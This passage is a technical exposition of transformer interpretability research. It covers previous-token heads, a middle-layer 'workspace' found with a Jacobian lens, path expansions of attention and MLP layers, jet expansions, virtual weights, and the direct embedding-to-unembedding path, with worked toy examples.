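The heads also specialize by stack, although not perfectly. The strongest previous-token heads in the state stacks put 71% to 89% of their attention on the preceding token, compared with 17% to 39% for the strongest in the prediction stacks. Heads in the prediction stacks were better on average at finding the earlier matches. When Kim removed the three strongest previous-token heads from a state stack, the loss on tokens the model could have copied from earlier text rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats. Removing control heads raised it by at most 0.020 nats.

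Separating the jobs also lowered the loss, from 2.865 nats for the ordinary transformer to 2.801 for Sequential with six layers in each stack. The two models matched in compute and non-embedding parameters. In one variant, the prediction layers continued the state's residual stream instead of starting a new one. Its loss was 0.025 nats higher than Sequential's, though Kim trained it only once. Sequential's new stream normally starts from a second embedding of the current token, but a fixed placeholder works about as well.

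### A middle band that is neither input nor output

The studies so far mostly describe a shift from representing the current token in early layers to representing the next token in late layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a long stretch of middle layers that fits neither description. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Anthropic model, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100, so L38 is 38% of the way through.

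Their tool is the Jacobian lens. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what a small change in a vector at layer $\ell$ would do to the final vectors, at the same position and at later ones. The researchers computed this effect on 1,000 short texts and averaged it into one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

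They then multiply the vector by $J_\ell$, normalize it, and unembed it. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly if the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write it at some point, even if the word isn't a candidate for the next token.

For example, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", the lens gives "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". None of these is the current token or the next one. The lens switches to "edly", which completes the word, only in the last few layers.

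On average, the lens's output is noisy and mostly uninterpretable up to about L38. From about L38 to about L92, the output contains words for concepts that persist over many positions. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the "workspace", after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. In the final layers, the lens's agreement with the model's next token rises steeply.

The early boundary has more support than the late one. The researchers say that they chose the late boundary somewhat post hoc, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band. The early boundary could be an artifact of the lens, which relies on an average effect across many layers and may fail in the first third of the network. But the researchers also tested it without the lens, by replacing a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and following the vector through the network.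 In the early layers, the vector's position between the two countries roughly matched the proportions of the mixture. From about L38, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them.

To find out what the middle content does, they suppressed it. At each position in a band of layers, they took the ten most active word directions, as measured by the lens, and removed the vector's component along each one. They did not remove directions for words among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which covered different ranges of layers.

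The heaviest version of the intervention reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions from near the ceiling to near zero. Performance on summarizing, translating, decoding a Caesar cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unmodified smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. The intervention affected performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's next-token prediction changed far less than on the two-step questions.

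Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists speaking fluently and recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need this content. The claim about fluency is right within limits. In a separate experiment on how models describe experiences, the researchers ablated only L38–54 because removing more directions, or ablating later layers, tended to make the text less coherent. The claim about facts needs more qualification. The model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions even under the heavy ablation, but TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, was among the tasks on which its performance fell below Haiku's level.

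A more targeted test used passages in Spanish and other languages. The researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been using information about the language that did not pass through the direction the lens had found.

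### Why the depths differ

Some of the spread may come from differences in the models' size, training and embeddings. But the choice of lens can also change the result for the same vectors. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 completes with "red" after identifying the subject as Mars. The tuned lens gives "red" from L38 onward. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives word fragments below L58, then "Mars" and "red". Someone using the tuned lens would call the vector output-oriented at L38, but the Jacobian lens still shows intermediate steps at that depth.

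Much of this difference arises because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity. Nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens there comes from its constant shift, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the vector being decoded.

A made-up example shows how one series of vectors could produce all of the published answers. In this example, the vector at the "Barack" position in "In 2008 Barack Obama won." has just three perpendicular components, one each for the current, next and previous tokens.

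| After | "Barack" | "Obama" | "2008" | Angle from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10 | 1 | 0 | |
| Layer 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 49° |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7° |
| Layer 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 21° |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 34° |

The vector rotates most in layer 1. A logit lens that compares the first two components shows "Obama" overtaking "Barack" in layer 3. A slightly noisy probe for "2008" would do well up to layer 3 and much worse in layer 4. After layers 1 and 2, the largest component belongs to neither the current token nor the next. These measurements are all correct, but they point to different layers, so a statement such as "the transition is at layer 3" is incomplete without the measure.

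The task may also not require the transition to happen at a single depth. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, studied artificial languages in which a hierarchy of rules generates sentences. The best possible predictor first works upward from the tokens to the abstract levels, then back down to the next token. With $L$ levels this takes $2L-1$ steps, and the downward half starts around the middle. In some of these languages, a shortcut compresses the downward half into one final step. Small trained transformers resembled one method or the other, depending on the amount of training data and how often the sentences mixed two languages. The researchers expect natural language to favour the longer method, but in principle the same task allows either a gradual transition over half the network or an abrupt one at the end.

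Their theory matched the trained transformers better when intermediate results faded by half at each step after the predictor used them than when they disappeared immediately after use. So a vector can become output-oriented without losing its earlier contents.

### From whole vectors to single paths

All of these depths describe whole vectors, which include the original embedding as one term at every layer, so we can't tell from them whether that term lowers the loss.

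If we fix the normalization, applying the logit lens after layer $\ell$ gives exactly the sum of all paths that enter no module after that layer. Applied to the bare embedding, the lens therefore measures only the direct path. In Gemma-2-2B, the top token at that point is usually the current one. But the top token is a crude summary of 256,000 scores. If the current token is "Barack", for example, the direct path could rank "Barack" first and still raise "Obama" well above the other candidates.

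After later layers, the lens covers many paths at once. An accurate prediction shows that these paths are useful together, but an inaccurate one doesn't show that each path is useless, since one large term, such as the current token's own score, can hide smaller ones. Lys and colleagues' finding that the change occurs at different depths for different tokens is ambiguous for the same reason. It rules out a single depth at which every vector changes, but it doesn't refute the common-location reading. The same module could convert every token's representation, with the total changing from current token to next token later wherever more of the input remained.

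The bigram subnetworks suggest that a useful short path may run from the embedding through the first MLP and straight to the unembedding, a path of length one, because they have more parameters in that MLP than anywhere else. However, they also have parameters in other layers, so some of their predictions may come from longer paths. Ablating weights in the first MLP doesn't isolate the short path either. Path patching could isolate it, but Chang and Bergen didn't use that method.

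Kim's state vectors carry useful information about the text without ever becoming output-oriented, so a vector can help the prediction without making the transition itself. But everything in the state stack reaches the output through at least one attention head in the prediction stack. That head or a later module could be doing the conversion, so the result doesn't show whether the per-path reading is correct.

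The workspace ablation removes directions from the whole stream, including whatever the embedding contributed along them, so it affects paths of every length. If the model still produces fluent text, ordinary prediction needs little from those ten directions, but the information it does need may still pass through dozens of modules. The failures are easier to connect to paths. For example, completing a sentence with "red" because its subject is Mars requires combining several earlier words, which a path that sees only the current token can't do.

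## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

We can't measure what one path contributes until we can separate it from the others. For transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues do this with ordinary algebra. They write the network as a product with one factor per layer and multiply it out, which gives a sum with one term per path. They leave out biases and normalization. Their models also add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so the residual stream starts as the token embedding and nothing else. (GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream itself, which gives every path a second possible starting point.)

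### One attention layer

With $t_j$ for the vector that picks out the token at position $j$, the stream there starts as $W_E t_j$. Head $h$ has attention weights $A^h_{ij}$, and we can combine its two matrices into $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. After the layer, the vector at position $i$ is

$$W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h W_E t_j$$

Multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

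$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path. Each remaining term is a path through one head, with its factors applied from right to left. $W_E$ embeds the token at position $j$, $W_V^h$ extracts part of that vector, $W_O^h$ writes the result into the stream at position $i$, and $W_U$ turns it into scores for the next token. The attention weight scales these scores. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the product in brackets is a table of about 2.5 billion entries for each head.

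Elhage and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once. In their notation, $A \otimes W$ means that $A$ mixes information across positions while $W$ acts on each position's vector separately. The identity matrix, $\text{Id}$, in the first slot means that nothing moves between positions. The model is then a product of three factors:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

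The standalone $\text{Id}$ in the middle factor is the residual connection. Multiplying out the product gives one path through this $\text{Id}$ and one through each head.

### Two attention layers

A second layer adds one more factor. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the sets of heads in the two layers,

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h \in H_2} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h \in H_1} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

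Now there are two choices to make, one per layer. Multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned} T = {} & \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \\ & + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) \\ & + \sum_{h_1 \in H_1,\, h_2 \in H_2} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big) \end{aligned}$$

The first two lines have the same form as in the one-layer model. The last line contains the paths that pass through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$.

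Suppose a first-layer head at the "Barack" position puts 0.5 of its weight on "2008", and a second-layer head at the "Obama" position puts 0.8 of its weight on "Barack". Together they carry information from "2008" to the "Obama" position with a weight of 0.4, plus the weight of any paths through other intermediate positions. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that two previous-token steps in a row may already carry information that far.

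Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, had already split the output of attention layers into terms that each follow one sequence of heads. They proved that without residual connections or MLPs, the output approaches a matrix of rank 1 extremely fast as layers are added, so every position ends up with nearly the same vector. In the expansion, removing the residual connections deletes the lone $\text{Id}$ from each layer's factor, which eliminates the short paths and leaves only those that enter a head in every layer.

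### How many paths there are

Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads per layer. Two such layers have one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and $12 \times 12 = 144$ paths through two heads, or 169 in total. In general, each layer offers a choice between skipping it and entering one of its $H$ heads, so $L$ layers have $(1+H)^L$ paths. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its heads alone would give the following counts:

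| Path length | 2 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 or more | 0 | about 23 trillion |

The average path in the 12-layer model enters about 11 heads, and fewer than one path in a billion enters two or fewer. Short paths could still matter, because this count gives every path equal weight, and most of the long ones could contribute very little or cancel each other out.

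### Measuring all paths of one length

Nobody can evaluate 23 trillion terms one by one, but Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure all the paths of a given length together. It takes a few runs of the model on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
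3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in run 2 and saving the new ones. The logits now include the single-head paths.
4. Repeat, always adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition lets in paths that are one head longer.

A model with one number in its stream shows why this works. The stream starts at 1, the first-layer head doubles what it reads, and the second-layer head triples what it reads.

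| Run | Outputs saved | Outputs added | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 9 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 2 and 9 | 12 |

The direct path contributes 1, the two single-head paths together add 5, and the path through both heads adds 6. In a language model, we would compare the loss after each run instead of the final value, which takes only 14 runs for a 12-layer model.

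In a small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads, called virtual heads, reduced the loss only slightly once the shorter paths were in place. This result doesn't show how much two-head paths would reduce the loss on their own. They concluded that the single-head paths through the second layer deserved more attention than those through the first. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

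### Attention patterns depend on other paths

The expansion treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. This is valid for any one text, because we can run the model once to record the weights and again with those weights held fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. But the model computes the weights itself, and the second-layer weights depend partly on the first-layer heads.

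With $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$ and $x_i$ for the stream after the first layer, a second-layer head gives position $j$ the score

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ are each the sum of 13 vectors, the embedding and 12 head outputs, so a single attention score expands into 169 products. The softmax then combines the scores of all positions. None of these products appear in the expansion of the logits.

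Suppose a second-layer head at the "Obama" position splits its attention between "2008" and "Barack". The embeddings alone give both tokens the same score, so each gets half the weight. The path from "2008" through this head would add 2 to the logit of "won" at full attention, so it adds 1 at half. Now suppose a first-layer head writes something at the "2008" position that raises the score of "2008" by $\ln 9$. The attention weight on "2008" rises to 0.9 and the path adds 1.8, although none of the matrices along it have changed.

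The induction heads in the two-layer model work this way. They attend to the right place to copy from because a first-layer head has already written, at each position, information about the previous token. Yet in the expansion, a path from an embedding through an induction head has length one. The measurement keeps the recorded attention patterns fixed, so the finding that two-head paths added little covers only what the heads move. It doesn't show that the layers work independently.

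The dependence was also stronger than Elhage and colleagues first reported. They later found a bug in a diagram of how strongly the heads affect each other. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that diagram, not the loss comparison.

A path of length one may therefore be useful because of modules it never enters. The direct path doesn't have this problem because it contains no attention weights. Paths through a single first-layer head mostly avoid it too, since that head's attention weights depend only on embeddings and positions.

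Later methods have the same gap. Anthropic researchers point out in Transformer Circuits Thread that their attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features affect each other and the output, leave out how attention is computed. In another update, they say the core remaining problem in this area is understanding why models attend where they do.

### Normalization rescales every path

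Layer normalization fits into the expansion except for the division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on all the paths at once. Elhage and colleagues treat this division as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through that normalization. A path is divided once for each head it enters and once more before the unembedding, so it is hard to compare the sizes of paths that enter different layers.

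Leaving biases aside, dividing by a single positive number can't change the order in which the direct path ranks the next tokens, but it can change the loss. Suppose "Obama" and "was" are the only two candidates, and the embedding of "Barack" favours "Obama" by 3 before division. The divisor is 2 in the full model, but it would be 1 for the embedding alone.

| Divisor | Lead of "Obama" | Probability of "Obama" | Loss if "Obama" follows | Loss if "was" follows |
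|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from the full run | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 nats | 1.70 nats |
| 1, from the embedding alone | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 3.05 nats |

Either row could count as the result for "the direct path alone", so any loss for a single path needs a stated divisor.

Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that the normalization only rescales. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this assumption when scoring attention heads in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 by their direct effect on the logits, and describes it as an approximation. The approximation should work well for small contributions, because a small added vector changes the divisor mainly through its component along the existing stream, and that component is often small in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The assumption is riskier for the original embedding, which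 can be a large part of the stream in early layers.

Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed all the normalization layers from every size of GPT-2. This raised the loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03. In the resulting models, direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding, gives the component's exact direct effect. So GPT-2 can predict well without the entanglement that normalization causes, though a particular path's value in the modified models may differ from its value in the originals.

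### An MLP can't be split among its inputs

MLPs are a bigger obstacle. The input to each neuron is still a sum over paths. If $w$ is the neuron's row of $W_{in}$ in a one-layer transformer, its input at position $i$ is

$$w W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, w W_{OV}^h W_E t_j$$

After the neuron, the algebra is linear again, at least for the last MLP, whose output goes straight to the unembedding. But between the two comes the activation function, and applying it to a sum is not the same as applying it to the parts. ReLU, one of the simplest activation functions, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the embedding of "Obama" contributes 3 to a neuron's input, and a head that has read "2008" contributes −2. Then

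$$\text{ReLU}(3 + (-2)) = 1, \qquad \text{ReLU}(3) + \text{ReLU}(-2) = 3$$

There is no single correct way to divide the output of 1 between the two. The embedding produces 3 by itself, but removing it from the sum lowers the output by only 1. The Shapley value gives 2 to the embedding and −1 to the head. We could also record that the neuron was on and treat it as a fixed multiplication by 1, much as the expansion treats attention weights. This gives 3 and −2, which also add up to 1, but whether the neuron was on depended on both contributions. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is also nonlinear.

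The direct path remains a separate term because the final sum still includes the original embedding. Paths that pass only through attention heads also remain separate terms if we hold the attention patterns fixed, but paths that enter an MLP do not.

This includes the path from the embedding through the first MLP to the unembedding, which looked promising because of the bigram subnetworks. In GPT-2, even the first MLP's input is the embedding plus the outputs of 12 attention heads. We can calculate what the MLP would output given the embedding alone, but that output is not a part of what it produces on real text.

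### Jet expansions and their remainders

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extended path expansion to nonlinear modules. They treat each attention layer or MLP as one block. If every block were a matrix $A_\ell$, the network would split exactly into $2^L$ paths, one for each subset $S$ of its $L$ blocks:

$$f = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,L\}} W_U \Big(\prod_{\ell \in S} A_\ell\Big) W_E$$

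The smallest GPT-2 has 24 such blocks, and would have about 16.8 million paths. For blocks that aren't linear, Chen and colleagues use jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off at some order. A zeroth-order jet of $f$ around a point $a$ is just the value $f(a)$. A first-order jet adds the slope:

$$J^1 f(a)(x) = f(a) + f'(a)(x - a)$$

When a block reads a sum $x = x_1 + x_2$, they expand it once around each part and take a weighted average:

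$$f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1\, J^k f(x_1)(x) + w_2\, J^k f(x_2)(x) + \delta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The remainder $\delta$ is the part that the weighted average does not capture. Applying the same step at every block, and again at the final normalization, expresses the network as a sum of paths plus a remainder.

For the neuron above, with parts 3 and −2 and a true output of 1, equal weights give:

| Order | Jet around 3 | Jet around −2 | Weighted average | Remainder |
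|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first-order expansion becomes exact if we give all the weight to the jet around 3. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that suitable weights always make the first-order expansion exact for residual networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. But to choose the weights, we have to know whether the sum is positive, so each weight depends on both parts. The first-order term around 3 also depends on both parts. It equals 1 because it includes the −2. Zeroth-order terms keep the parts separate, but they leave a remainder that may be large.

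Raising the order doesn't necessarily shrink the remainder. A Taylor expansion is accurate near its starting point, but here each starting point is one part of the sum and can be far from the whole sum. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate it. The rewriting isn't unique, because it depends on the chosen starting points, order and weights.

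Chen and colleagues tested how well some expansions matched GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. Over 100 sentences, the average cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's ranged from about 0.85 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity depends on the average logit, which has no effect on predictions. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (0, 2) favour different tokens and have a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.98. These expansions also use the outputs of many blocks, or a whole intermediate vector, so we can learn little about short paths from the result. They expect a large remainder for paths that use only the current token, since the model does far more than bigram prediction.

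For every token in the vocabulary, they also computed the prediction made by the short path from the embedding through each MLP straight to the output. In Llama-2-7B, the path through MLP 6 favours completing words with "-ing". Removing that MLP lowered the logits for these completions by 14.61, while removing a similar MLP from OLMo-7B lowered them by only 0.58. Both results are consistent with short MLP paths carrying useful information, but removing an MLP also removes every longer path through it.

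Their direct path applies the final normalization to the bare embedding, which corresponds to the lower row of the divisor table.

### Paths in the algebra and paths that matter

A path can have a large term in the expansion but almost no effect on the model's predictions, sometimes because another path cancels it. If a head promotes "won" and a later module removes what the head wrote, the short path through the head looks useful, but the longer path through both modules undoes its effect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* documents later heads and MLPs removing what earlier ones wrote, and uses these cases to construct prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading.

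Another reason is that the matrices have too few dimensions to set every entry freely. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with four heads, an MLP and 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalization, so its paths add up without a shared divisor. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so about 2.1 million parameters determine all 16.8 million token-pair entries in the table $W_U W_E$. To make one entry large, training may have to make others large that serve no purpose.

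Turner and colleagues call each entry of such a product a virtual weight. To handle paths through the MLP, they trained a transcoder, a substitute that predicts the MLP's output using 4,096 more interpretable units called features. They then added the transcoder's error back to its output. With this substitute, virtual weights connect tokens, features and logits in six ways. "Tokens" here includes the 1,024 positions, because the model adds a position vector to the stream.

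| Virtual weights | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | direct path | 21.0 million |
| Tokens through a head to logits | single-head paths | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features | input to the MLP | 21.0 million |
| Tokens through a head to features | input to the MLP | 83.9 million |
| Features to logits | output of the MLP | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to tokens | attention scores | 104.9 million |

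To find out which of these 331 million weights matter, they estimated how much the model's output probabilities would change if each one were zero. They call this a weight's effectiveness. For a direct-path weight $w$ from one token to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 when the first token is the current one and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the full model's probability for token $j$. A large weight has almost no effect if its token is rare, or if the other paths make token $j$ very unlikely whenever it occurs.

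Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

Most virtual weights therefore do almost nothing. But the percentages apply to all six types together, so we can't conclude that 70% of the direct path's weights can be removed. Removing 70% of the entries also doesn't remove 70% of the paths, since the direct path alone has 21 million entries and may keep its important ones. The remaining 30% is still about 99 million weights, 34 times the model's parameter count. The model performed much worse with only 1% of the virtual weights, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has.

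A weight can be effective without improving the predictions, so Turner and colleagues removed individual weights and measured how the loss changed. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful, meaning that they reduced the loss on average. The weights with the strongest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

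The raw size of a weight is a much poorer guide. The direct path's largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, which promote sensible upper-case continuations such as "T" and "E".

After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct next token is "E", but none of the model's paths predicts it alone. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first, the attention paths together rank "ely" first, and the MLP ranks "ATION" first. The full model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

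## The direct path from embedding to unembedding

The direct path is the easiest term of the expansion to study separately, because a transformer with no layers consists of nothing else.

### A transformer with no layers

If we delete every head and MLP from a transformer, only the two tables remain. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. Leaving out normalization, its logits at position $i$ are

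$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

The formula depends only on the current token $t_i$. Without attention, no information moves between positions, so the model makes the same prediction after "Barack" in a news report as in a recipe. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with one column per current token and one row per next token. The model can only look up the current token's column, so it can express only bigram predictions.

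The loss is lowest when the softmax of each column matches how often each token really comes next. Adding a constant to all the logits changes nothing, so for current token $u$ and next token $v$ the ideal entry is

$$(W_U W_E)_{v,u} = \ln P(v \mid u) + c_u$$

where $c_u$ can be any number. Elhage and colleagues point out a parallel with a 2014 observation by Levy and Goldberg, that many early word embeddings amount to factorizing a matrix of log-likelihoods.

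A real model can only approximate this ideal, because its tables have too few dimensions to set every entry freely.

In a deeper model, $W_U W_E$ is only one term of the sum. The other paths also learn bigram statistics, so the ideal direct path supplies only what they leave out. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama". A direct path that does this well could still be a poor bigram model by itself.

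### Four tokens in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: "Barack", "Obama", "won" and the full stop. In the training text, "Obama" always comes after "Barack", a full stop always comes after "won", and "Barack" always comes after a full stop. After "Obama", "won" and the full stop are equally common. These two-dimensional tables fit that text quite well:

| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
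|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | (1, 0) | (0, −3) |
| "Obama" | (−1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| "won" | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| "." | (0, −1) | (−3, 0) |

If the current token is "Barack", the logit of "Obama" is the inner product of (3, 0) and (1, 0), which is 3. The logits of "Barack", "won" and the full stop are 0, 0 and −3. Exponentiating all four gives 20.09, 1, 1 and 0.05, which sum to 22.14, so the probability of "Obama" is 20.09 / 22.14, or 0.907. The next table gives the probabilities after each token, with the logits in brackets.

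| Current token | "Barack" | "Obama" | "won" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 0.045 (0) | 0.907 (3) | 0.045 (0) | 0.002 (−3) |
| "Obama" | 0.001 (−3) | 0.001 (−3) | 0.499 (3) | 0.499 (3) |
| "won" | 0.045 (0) | 0.002 (−3) | 0.045 (0) | 0.907 (3) |
| "." | 0.907 (3) | 0.045 (0) | 0.002 (−3) | 0.045 (0) |

After "Barack" the loss is 0.10 nats, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess, and longer unembedding vectors would reduce it further. After "Obama" the loss is 0.696 nats, and no bigram model can get below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the vocabulary also included "2008", and "won" always followed "Obama" in sentences containing "2008", an attention head, unlike the direct path, could bring this loss close to zero.

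The example also shows a drawback of having few dimensions. The embeddings of "Barack" and "won" are exact opposites, so "won" lowers the logit of every token whose logit "Barack" raises. This does no harm here, but in a larger vocabulary some such side effects would make predictions worse.

In this model, the logit lens gives "Obama" at the "Barack" position before any layer has run. The vector at that position never decodes to "Barack".

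### The same contribution at every depth

Now we put the layers back. If $u_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$, its raw score after layer $\ell$ is

$$u_v \cdot x_\ell = u_v \cdot W_E t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_v \cdot (a_k + m_k)$$

The first term is the direct path's contribution. It doesn't contain $\ell$, so it is the same before the first layer, halfway through and at the end. For example, suppose the direct path favours "Barack" over "Obama" by 3, and the modules gradually add evidence for "Obama":

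| After layer | Direct path | All other paths | Total lead of "Obama" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

The total changes sign between layers 4 and 8, so a study using the logit lens would place a transition there, even though the direct path's contribution doesn't change.

Normalization rescales the direct path's contribution by a different amount at each layer, but it can't change the order in which that path ranks tokens. A tuned lens applies a different trained map at each layer, so it could show the contribution changing with depth, but that change would come from the maps.

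The direct path therefore goes through no transition inside the layers. The earlier objection that the embedding is output-oriented from the start fairly describes the four-token model.

For real models, it is at best partly right. In untied models, the embedding doesn't favour the current token when read through the lens, but it doesn't necessarily favour the next one either. Lopardo and colleagues found that the best rotation of one table onto the other raises the similarity between the embedding and unembedding tables from about zero to 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.440 in OLMo-1B. The tables have partly similar shapes but different orientations, which would make sense if the layers do much of the rotation.

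*Bigram Subnetworks* finds modest correlations between the tables' predictions and true bigram predictions, which is also evidence against the objection. Chang and Bergen conclude that the tables alone don't recreate the bigram structure of a zero-layer model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a direct path that only fills gaps left by the rest of the model would also correlate poorly with true bigram predictions.

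High correlations can mislead too. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the tables alone reached a correlation of 0.680, the same as the full model. But a predictor based only on token frequency would also correlate with a bigram model, because both have high losses on rare tokens. Chang and Bergen kept the normalization parameters, and GPT-2's final normalization adds a learned shift. The unembedding turns this shift into a fixed score for each possible next token, whatever the current token is. Some of the 0.680 may therefore not depend on the current token.

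### What a shared table rules out

With tied embeddings, the direct path is much more restricted. If $e_u$ is the embedding of token $u$, then $W_U = W_E^\top$ and

$$(W_U W_E)_{v,u} = e_v \cdot e_u = e_u \cdot e_v = (W_U W_E)_{u,v}$$

The table of scores is symmetric, so "Barack" must raise the score of "Obama" as much as "Obama" raises the score of "Barack". But in English, "Obama" comes right after "Barack" much more often than the reverse.

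If all embeddings also have the same length $r$, and $\theta$ is the angle between two of them, then

$$e_v \cdot e_u = r^2 \cos\theta \le r^2 = e_u \cdot e_u$$

The two sides are equal only if the vectors are identical, so the direct path always ranks a repetition of the current token first.

Unequal lengths allow some exceptions. After "Barack", "Obama" outscores "Barack" if $e_{\text{Obama}} \cdot e_{\text{Barack}}$ is greater than $\lVert e_{\text{Barack}} \rVert^2$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so "Obama" must have the longer vector. Take (1, 0) for "Barack" and (2, 1) for "Obama":

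| Current token | Score of "Barack" | Score of "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 1 | 2 |
| "Obama" | 2 | 5 |

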